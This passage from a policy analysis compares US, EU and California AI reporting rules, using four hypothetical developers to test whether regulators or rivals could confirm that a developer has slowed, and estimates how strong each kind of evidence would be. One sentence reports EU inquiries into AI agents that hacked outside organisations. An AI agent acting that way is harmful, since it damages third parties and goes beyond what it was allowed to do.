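If efficiency triples each year, D's progress has fallen from sixfold growth a year (about 2.6 doublings) to threefold (about 1.6), a slowdown of 39%. If efficiency grows fiftyfold, D has slowed by only 15%. D has not slowed at all if its efficiency growth has risen from threefold to sixfold. That is conceivable, since METR found that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's speedup. A is the only one of the four that has clearly slowed, because it progresses at less than half its old pace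 in every row.

Holding compute constant might slow D more than the table suggests. Epoch AI discusses evidence that some new methods help more in larger training runs. In one set of experiments, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP but 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. If many improvements work like this, D's efficiency will grow more slowly once its runs stop getting bigger. But Epoch AI also notes that models had recently improved without much growth in training compute, and thinks better training data is the more likely reason.

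### What each developer would file

| Developer | US order and proposed rule | EU duties and code | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: halves research and training compute | Notices listing a large run; answers to questions could give 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Notice of 5.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP if it plans to sell the model; later forecasts of the next risk tier | Regular risk summaries; no transparency report unless it releases the model |
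| B: keeps its pace, releases nothing | Notices listing a large run; answers could give 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP | Notice of 2.0 × 10²⁷ FLOP, or none if it never plans to sell the model; forecasts probably unchanged | Risk summaries that should cover the new model; no transparency report |
| C: many small runs, more internal use | Notices listing new clusters but no training runs | Notices for four small models; flagship's recorded compute rises from 1.0 to 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP | Risk summaries; transparency reports for substantially modified versions of the flagship, none for the small models |
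| D: same compute, better methods | Notices listing a large run; answers could give 10²⁷ FLOP | Notice of 1.0 × 10²⁷ FLOP; documentation and a model report at release | Risk summaries; transparency report at release |

### Why A and B look alike to the public

If efficiency triples each year, A's new model is barely better than its flagship, so A has little reason to release it. B has decided not to release its model. California requires a transparency report only when a developer makes a model available to a third party, as Mayer Brown (2025) explains, and the EU requires a public summary only when a developer puts a model on the market, so neither A nor B would publish either document in 2027. Both would have to review their safety frameworks, but they wouldn't have to include the size of a training run. The risk summaries California requires might differ between A and B, but they are exempt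 from public records requests, according to CalMatters.

The public record could even make A look faster than B. If efficiency grew tenfold, A's new model would have 2.5 times the effective compute of its flagship, and A might well release it. Rivals would then see a new model from A and nothing from B, even though A was the one that had slowed.

Moving chips from research to serving customers would let A cut its prices or raise its usage limits, which customers might notice. But developers also make these changes when a competitor undercuts them or when their models become cheaper to run.

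### Would the US rule have separated A from B?

The US rule would probably have distinguished A from B better than any law now in force, but only because Commerce could have asked follow-up questions. A's run is five times the reporting threshold and B's is 20 times, so both would have listed a run in the notice due on April 15. The draft in the Federal Register (2024) did not require the notice to include the run's size. If Commerce had asked for it, A would have had to answer 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and B 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP. B would have had to file the notice and answer the question even though it did not plan to release its model.

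Commerce's questions would also have to cover the results of red-team tests. If both developers repeated last year's tests, B's new model should do much better than its old one at tasks such as finding software vulnerabilities, while A's should do only slightly better. Those results would be more direct evidence of each developer's pace than the size of its training run.

The EU's notices could distinguish A from B at about the same time of year, as long as both developers planned to sell their models. The AI Office would receive an estimate of 5.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP from A and 2.0 × 10²⁷ from B. But B could plan to use its model only for research, and A might decide that its model was not worth selling. It would then be unclear whether either owed a notice. The forecasts that the code requires would become more important, because only A would have a reason to move its dates back.

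### C would seem to have stopped

Under the US rule, C could look slower than A. None of C's ten runs exceeds 10²⁶ FLOP, so its notices would list new computing clusters but no training runs. A, which has slowed, would still have to list a training run. Commerce might argue that six rounds of post-training on the same flagship count as a single run of 5.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but the draft contains no rule for adding runs.

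A strategy similar to C's has already worked. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because new post-training methods could get the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer that spends $2 million on post-training could cut its pretraining from $200 million to $20 million and still match the earlier model. Yet OpenAI's projected spending on research compute, including experiments, rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Anyone who judged OpenAI's pace by the size of its final training run would have thought it was slowing.

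The EU's rules would reveal more about C. Training each of its four small models took nine times the EU's compute threshold, so C would have to notify the Commission of all four if it planned to sell them. The EU treats the improved versions of the flagship as one model, so the extra post-training would appear in that model's documentation once C released those versions. If the AI Office requested all these documents and added up the new compute, it would get 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP for C and 5 × 10²⁶ for A. Each had used 10²⁷ the year before.

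None of these reports would have to measure C's greater use of AI in research, but some signs of such a change can be public. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* describes an analysis of the code for Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. The share of working days on which contributors added code that would have taken very high effort rose from about 2% to about 8% in a year. Such evidence is useful, but C could prevent outsiders from collecting it by keeping its code private.

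### D's compute figures need test scores

D's EU documents would give the same training compute two years in a row, and an official with only those figures might wrongly conclude that D had stalled. D's new model is for sale, so outsiders can test it. If they measured how much better it was than the last one, the official could calculate how much D's efficiency had improved.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) provides a way to do this. It puts models on a common capability scale and relates their scores to the logarithm of their training compute. If training compute stays the same, then:

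efficiency growth = exp(rise in score ÷ 0.168)

The central estimate is that scores would rise by about 0.3 a year at constant compute, which implies that efficiency grows roughly sixfold a year. On this scale, a developer that doubled its compute and tripled its efficiency each year would also gain about 0.3 a year. If D's score rises by 0.3 in 2027, D has kept its old pace without using more compute. If it rises by 0.18, D's efficiency has only tripled and its pace has fallen by about 39%. These calculations are rough, and the same method gives estimates ranging from no efficiency growth to fiftyfold growth, depending on the family of models.

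Outsiders can rarely do the calculation because they don't know the training compute. Costa (2026) examined 62 models in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* and found no compute estimate for 19 of the 27 closed ones, including every closed model released in 2026. The EU's documentation would give the AI Office confidential compute figures, which it could combine with public test scores.

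Besides helping to check on D, better efficiency figures would help forecast AI progress. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models whether AI progress could keep accelerating without more compute or human researchers. Progress kept accelerating in 49% of simulations overall, but in none of the fifth with the slowest efficiency growth and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. The rate of efficiency growth accounted for more of the uncertainty than all the other inputs combined.

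Faster efficiency growth also brings models below fixed reporting thresholds sooner. If efficiency triples each year, a model that took 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train last year takes 5 × 10²⁵ this year. A developer that wanted only to match that model could fall below the US and Californian thresholds, though it would still be well above the EU's. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, which is Epoch AI's best guess, the developer would need only 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and matching the same model a year later would put it below the EU's threshold too. *The Closing Window* (2026), which cites estimates from threefold to sixtyfold, concludes that thresholds would have to fall as efficiency rises, and that dangerous models might eventually need so little compute that developers could train them on small clusters nobody monitors.

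### Illustrative likelihood ratios

The percentages in this table are illustrative, not estimated from data. Each is the chance of a finding that might suggest slowing. The last three columns show A's percentage divided by each of the other developers' percentages.

| Finding at the end of 2027 | A | B | C | D | A against B | A against C | A against D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public record: no new or improved flagship on sale | 80% | 100% | 20% | 5% | 0.8 | 4 | 16 |
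| US rule: no reported run more than half the size of last year's | 90% | 10% | 90% | 10% | 9 | 1 | 9 |
| EU: new training compute on file at most half of last year's | 90% | 45% | 15% | 10% | 2 | 6 | 9 |
| SB 53: no sign of a much better model in the risk summaries | 80% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The US row assumes that Commerce asked about the size of each run. B gets 45% in the EU row because it might never plan to sell its model, and the AI Office could then have nothing on file. D's 10% allows for changes in how a developer counts its compute. The California figures are close together because the summaries can be vague.

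The US rule distinguishes A most clearly from B, with a likelihood ratio of 9, but on run sizes alone it cannot distinguish A from C. An observer usually doesn't know which of the others a developer might be. If a developer that hasn't slowed is equally likely to resemble B, C or D, its average chance of producing the US finding is 37%, so the overall likelihood ratio is only 2.5. An observer who initially saw a 20% chance that the developer had slowed would raise that to 38%. The EU finding would have a ratio of 3.9 and raise it from 20% to 49%.

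### The case for combining weak evidence

The best argument against dismissing these reports is that observers can combine them. A developer that wanted to look slow would have to fool several agencies, its investors and anyone who tests its models. Five independent findings with a likelihood ratio of only 2 each would have a combined ratio of 32, enough to raise an observer's probability of a slowdown from 20% to 89%.

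The US and EU reports would work particularly well together, because the EU's duties cover the small runs missing from US reports, and the US rule covers unreleased models, including those kept for a developer's own research, which the EU's duties leave out. If the two findings are independent for each developer, the chance of getting both is 81% for A, 4.5% for B, 13.5% for C and 1% for D. The average for the last three is 6.3%, so the combined ratio is about 13, and the observer's confidence that the developer has slowed rises from 20% to 76%. That would be just enough for a developer with three times as much to lose as to gain by slowing. Adding California's summaries would raise the figure to 86%.

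Without the US rule, the EU and California findings have a combined likelihood ratio of 7.7, which raises the observer's probability only to 66%. This is a serious argument for reviving something like that rule, despite its flaws.

### When combining fails

Multiplying likelihood ratios overstates the evidence when several findings have the same cause. If a developer releases no models, it publishes no Californian transparency report and no EU training summary, and nobody can add a new score for it to a public capability index. Each absence might be four times as likely for A as for C. Someone who started out 20% sure that the developer was A rather than C, and multiplied the three ratios to get 64, would end up 94% sure. But the three absences all follow from the lack of a release, so together they count as one piece of evidence with a ratio of 4, which raises the probability to only 50%.

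Public evidence on chips and power would look the same for all four developers. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists an estimate that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Such totals are useful for catching a developer that builds a secret data centre, and they would be good evidence of slowing if A had cancelled its chip orders. But A kept buying chips and allocated them to customers. The likelihood ratios for its chip purchases and its electricity use are both 1, so even combined they are no evidence that A slowed.

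Evidence on hiring could be misleading. Developer A might keep recruiting engineers to serve its customers, while C might recruit fewer researchers because AI was doing more of their work. An outsider who counted job advertisements could easily conclude that C, not A, had slowed.

The US and EU reports could both miss a developer that combined B's strategy with C's by keeping every run below 10²⁶ FLOP and never releasing the results. It would have no training runs to report to Commerce and might have nothing new on file in the EU. If this developer is as likely as A to produce both findings, and half of all developers that haven't slowed behave like it, the combined ratio drops from 13 to 1.9. The observer would then put the probability that the developer has slowed at 32% instead of 76%.

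Company accounts might distinguish the two developers. Research spending is a poor measure of pace in general, but A's should fall when it moves chips from research to serving customers, while the other developer's should not. If 80% of developers like A reported a fall, and only 10% of those that hadn't slowed did, a reported fall would raise the observer's probability that the developer had slowed from 32% to 79%. This works only if compute is a large share of research costs and the developer publishes accounts.

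However, run sizes, chip purchases and research spending measure what a developer puts into its research, not what it gets out. A's effective compute would still have grown sixfold if its efficiency had improved twelvefold while its training compute halved. Twelvefold would be a huge jump from threefold, but a developer might manage it if AI had made its researchers far more productive, and its compute records and accounts could look just the same. If an observer thinks there is a one in four chance that this has happened, even perfect evidence that A has halved its compute cannot make the observer more than 75% sure that A has slowed.

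## Who can read the reports and who checks them

Nearly all the evidence that could distinguish Developer A from the other three would be in government files. A rival deciding whether to slow down too would not see those files, so it would have to rely on what the developer or an official chose to reveal. It would also want to know whether anybody had checked the files.

### What stays confidential

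The Defense Production Act has the strictest secrecy rule. According to the act's text on GovInfo, the US government's document service, officials may not disclose information if the president deems it confidential or if the company that supplied it asked for confidentiality. Anyone who deliberately breaks this rule faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. Developers would almost certainly have asked for confidentiality, so no rival, American or foreign, would have seen the quarterly notices that Commerce proposed. The president can lift the protection by finding that secrecy harms national defence. A president who wanted to show China that American developers had slowed could perhaps argue that an AI race endangered the country.

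In the EU, Article 78 of the AI Act requires officials to protect trade secrets, including source code. They may request only the data they strictly need, and must delete it once it has served its purpose. This could make it hard to measure a developer's pace, because figures for three models could take two years or more to collect, and an official might have to delete the first set before the third arrived. Companies that signed the Code of Practice keep old documentation for ten years, so the AI Office could ask for it again, but only if it had a reason under the Act.

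The same article lets the Commission share confidential information with regulators outside the EU that have agreed to keep it confidential, but it has no equivalent provision for companies. A British regulator could therefore read OpenAI's compute estimates under such an agreement, but Anthropic could not.

More information is public in California, but developers can redact trade secrets and security details from their public documents if they explain the redactions and keep the full text for five years, according to PolicyRisk, a site that summarises legislation. The state can share incident reports with the Legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). This power does not appear to cover the summaries of risk from internal use, which would be more useful for judging a developer's pace.

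| Report | What the public and rivals see | Who else may receive it |
|---|---|---|
| Quarterly notices to Commerce (proposed) | Nothing | Anyone, if the president lifts the protection |
| EU notices and technical documentation | A list of models with systemic risk; limited details for companies building on a model | National regulators; foreign regulators under a confidentiality agreement |
| EU frameworks and model reports | At most summaries without sensitive commercial information | Foreign regulators, on the same terms |
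| California frameworks and transparency reports | Redacted versions | Anyone can read the redacted versions |
| California summaries of risk from internal use | Nothing | No express power to share |
| California incident reports | Nothing about a named company | The Legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies |

Domestic and foreign rivals have the same rights to these documents, but foreign rivals may be worse off in practice. An American company can usually buy access to a competitor's model and test it. A Chinese company may not be able to if the developer refuses to serve customers in China, and the Chinese government has less influence over the officials who hold the files.

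### What the AI Office can inspect

*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three powers, designed to escalate, that the office has had since August 2, 2026. The office can demand documents and information, evaluate a model itself, and require the provider to act, in extreme cases by withdrawing the model from the market. The Commission can fine a provider that ignores a request for information or gives an incomplete or misleading answer.

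*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets officials who are evaluating a model ask for its weights and source code, access to the infrastructure that hosts it, and every level of access that the provider's own employees have. They can also make the provider switch off logs that would record what the officials do. In some ways this goes further than METR's access at Anthropic, which did not include trying the unreleased models.

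An evaluator with these powers could run the same private tests on three successive models without relying on the developer's own results. That would probably be enough to tell whether Developer D, which sells its new model, had slowed substantially.

However, the office needs a reason that the Act permits. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 92 Power to Conduct Evaluations* reproduces the two permitted reasons: checking compliance when the information already gathered is insufficient, and investigating systemic risks. Finding out whether a developer has slowed is not one of them, but an official investigating loss of control could reasonably ask how fast the models were improving.

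The Act would be harder to apply to Developer B's unreleased model. It does not cover models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development", as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. B could claim this exemption, but the Commission could answer that a company using a model to build its next commercial product has more than a scientific purpose.

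In a related dispute, the Commission has already opened inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents hacked outside organisations (Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). Both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026). Lawyers cited in the same article argue that the research exemption places testing outside the Act. If the Commission wins that argument, it will have stronger grounds to ask about models like B's.

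The powers have not yet produced any known evidence about pace. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said the first requests, in August, went to only some of the leading developers because the Commission was already in close contact with others. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* lists the subjects of the requests as model security, outside evaluators' access and monitoring after release. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. All the reported steps are requests for information rather than evaluations.

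The office is also small. The unit that uses the new powers has 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), and Christoph cites a recommendation from Pour Demain, a think tank, to expand it to at least 160 by 2030. Measuring pace alone would require fewer people than that. METR's assessment of Anthropic took about 28 person-weeks, so assessing five developers once a year would take 140 person-weeks, or about three people working full time. Assessing them every quarter would take about 13 people. But the unit has many other duties, and it would need people who could do METR's kind of work.

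### Penalties for false statements

California has no comparable routine inspections. Its Attorney General can investigate a suspected violation and should have records to examine, because developers must keep unredacted documents. SB 53 bans false statements about catastrophic risk but excuses those that were reasonable and made in good faith. A press release falsely claiming that a company had halved its research compute might fall outside the ban if it did not mention risk.

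The US reporting rule would have put individuals at greater risk. Under general federal law, someone who knowingly makes a materially false statement to a federal agency can go to prison for up to five years. An executive might take that threat more seriously than a fine on the company, particularly one of at most $1 million. The EU's maximum fine is much larger, but the company pays that too.

### Checking that nothing is missing

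These penalties work better against lies than against omissions. A developer could report one training run accurately and say nothing about a larger one. An official needs the records of the reported run to check its figure, but to rule out other runs, the official has to account for all the chips the developer could have used, including rented ones and those in other countries.

In 1991, nuclear inspectors uncovered a secret weapons programme in Iraq, where they had been inspecting declared nuclear material for years. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has since put much more effort into checking that countries' declarations are complete as well as correct.

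The EU's penalty for incomplete answers helps, but whether an answer is complete depends on the question. If the AI Office asks for the documentation of every model on the market, a developer can answer fully without mentioning an unreleased one. It would be better to ask for a list of every training run above 10²⁵ FLOP since a given date, whatever the developer planned to do with the model. B would then have to disclose its run, lie about it or argue that the exemption allowed it to refuse.

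Even a thorough audit of chips would leave some room to cheat. Suppose that a developer has the equivalent of a million H100s, which provide about 2.2 billion chip-hours in a 91-day quarter. If 6% of those went unexplained, roughly the error that Dean and Larsen expect even with extra checks, the developer could use them for a secret run at 40% of peak speed:

131 million chip-hours × 3,600 seconds × 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second ≈ 1.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP

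This is nearly twice California's threshold, but less than a fifth of the 10²⁷ FLOP used for the flagship models in the hypothetical cases. The effect on pace would also be modest. If a developer declared that it spent 20% of its compute on improving capabilities but spent 26%, it would progress about 14% faster than it claimed, assuming, as Gan does, that pace depends on the square root of research compute. A rival might tolerate that, but it would worry more about a data centre that the developer had left out of the audit.

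### Employees who know about a secret run

Employees can reveal omissions that no document shows. People who work with a provider can securely report possible violations through the AI Office's online tool, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). An engineer in San Francisco could use the tool, but might struggle to enforce European protections against retaliation by an American employer.

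According to the law firm ZwillGen, SB 53 requires anonymous internal reporting channels. SB 53 also protects employees who report a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, but only if their jobs involve assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who notices an undeclared training run but whose only job is to keep the cluster running may not qualify. California's general whistleblower law protects other employees who reasonably believe they are reporting illegal conduct, but secretly breaking an informal promise to slow may be legal. If the promise were in the developer's framework, breaking it would be a violation that employees could report.

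How much a rival should infer from a lack of whistleblower reports depends on how many people would know about a secret run. If 200 people knew, and each independently had a 1% chance of reporting it within a year, there would be an 87% chance of at least one report. Assuming there are no false reports, a year without one would then be about 7.5 times as likely if there were no secret run as if there were one. If AI agents did most of the work and only 30 people knew, the chance of a report would fall to 26% and the ratio to about 1.4. Whistleblowing may therefore become less effective as developers automate their research. Because officials keep the reports they receive confidential, they would also have to tell the rival that they had received none.

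### Could a government vouch for a developer?

A government could read the confidential reports, check them and announce only that a developer had slowed. The IAEA works roughly this way, publishing its conclusions but keeping confidential much of what countries declare to it. To do this for AI developers, a government would need legal authority, capable staff and the trust of whoever received the announcement.

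The developer's consent is the easiest source of legal authority for officials to announce whether it has slowed. A developer that has slowed and wants its rivals to follow has good reason to agree. One that has not slowed has little to gain from an honest announcement, so a refusal would be some evidence that it hasn't. Without consent, even a short statement could reveal confidential business information, and news of a slowdown could move the share price of a publicly traded developer.

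EU law also gives officials a way to check a developer's promise to slow down. Christoph explains that if a provider offers commitments to address a systemic risk during talks with the AI Office, the Commission can make them legally binding. A developer could offer to wait 60 days before using each new model in AI research, arguing that this reduces the risk of losing control. The office would then have a reason to ask when training ended and when researchers first used the model. Under the implementing regulation, the Commission can reopen closed proceedings if a company breaks a binding commitment or if the decision relied on incomplete information. A developer presumably could not cancel a binding commitment without the Commission, whereas California lets developers change their frameworks on their own. But the Commission would have to accept that slowing down addressed a risk in the EU,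 and the research exemption could still be an obstacle.

The staff would need to add up chip-hours, read training code and judge how much a new method improves a model. The AI Office can appoint outside experts, but it has to consider whether they had contracts with a provider in at least the previous 12 months. This rule is sensible, though it could exclude some of the few people with recent experience of such work.

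Trust is likely to be the hardest to get. Suppose that a government's inspectors would certify 90% of developers that had slowed and, by mistake, 5% of those that had not. A certificate would then have a likelihood ratio of 18 and raise an observer's probability that a developer had slowed from 20% to 82%. If the observer thinks there is a one in five chance that the government would issue the certificate whatever its inspectors found, the ratio drops to 3.8 and the probability rises only to 49%. With perfect inspectors, it would still reach only 56%.

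OpenAI might well believe the US government about Anthropic, unless it suspected favouritism. The Chinese government would have much more reason to doubt an American announcement that American companies had slowed, and the US government would have the same doubts about a Chinese one. The European Commission might be more believable than either, since most of the leading developers are not European, but China could still see it as an American ally. Christoph mentions an international network that is developing shared methods for evaluating models, and names the EU, the United States, Britain, Japan and South Korea as members, but not China. Shared methods would make it easier for members to accept each other's findings.

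A developer would need less trust in its rivals if its own representatives could see their evidence. The implementing regulation already lets a company defending itself against a possible fine nominate outside lawyers and technical experts to read unredacted documents in the Commission's file, which may include other firms' secrets. These lawyers and experts cannot be the company's employees and may not tell it what the documents contain. Under a slowdown agreement, each developer's nominated experts could similarly inspect the others' records and report only whether the agreed conditions had been met. The regulation does not permit that use, so it would need a new law or a contract between the developers. Governments would also worry about espionage if the experts came from a rival country.

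### Trade secrets and the risk of encouraging a race

Telling rivals more carries two real risks. They could use the information to catch up, which is the reason Anthropic gave for redacting METR's evidence. News that a competitor is speeding up could also persuade a developer that slowing down is too risky. In Gan's model, leaked secrets would presumably count as a cost of monitoring, and higher costs make an agreement break down sooner.

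Developers can, however, keep information from competitors without keeping it from regulators. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) criticises Article 78 as unbalanced in practice, calls the choice between transparency and secrecy a false one, and proposes giving regulators confidential but enforceable access. The 2026 implementing regulation partly provides this by letting officials inspect weights and code while binding outside experts to secrecy. The remaining question is how much officials should pass on.

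Officials might need to pass on only two figures about Developer A. The first is the compute it used for research and training, divided by the previous year's amount. The second is the rise in its best model's score on a fixed set of tests, divided by the previous year's rise, which would show whether better algorithms had made up for the lost compute. Because both figures are ratios, they would not reveal the size of the developer's clusters, its methods or its actual scores. Officials could disclose even less by giving ranges, or by saying only whether both figures were below one half.

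This would reveal far less than the evidence Anthropic redacted, but a rival would still learn that A had become easier to overtake. No redaction can remove that risk, because it comes from the same fact A wants to prove. A could reduce the risk by asking officials to release the figures only if its rivals agreed to release theirs at the same time.

Readers of a summary figure also cannot see how sensitive it is to the method. METR published how its estimate for Anthropic changed with the choice of models, so outsiders could argue about it. An official who announced a single number could choose the more convenient one. The developers would therefore have to agree on the tests, the baseline and the rules for counting compute before any of them slowed. They would also have to let outside experts try other assumptions on the confidential data.
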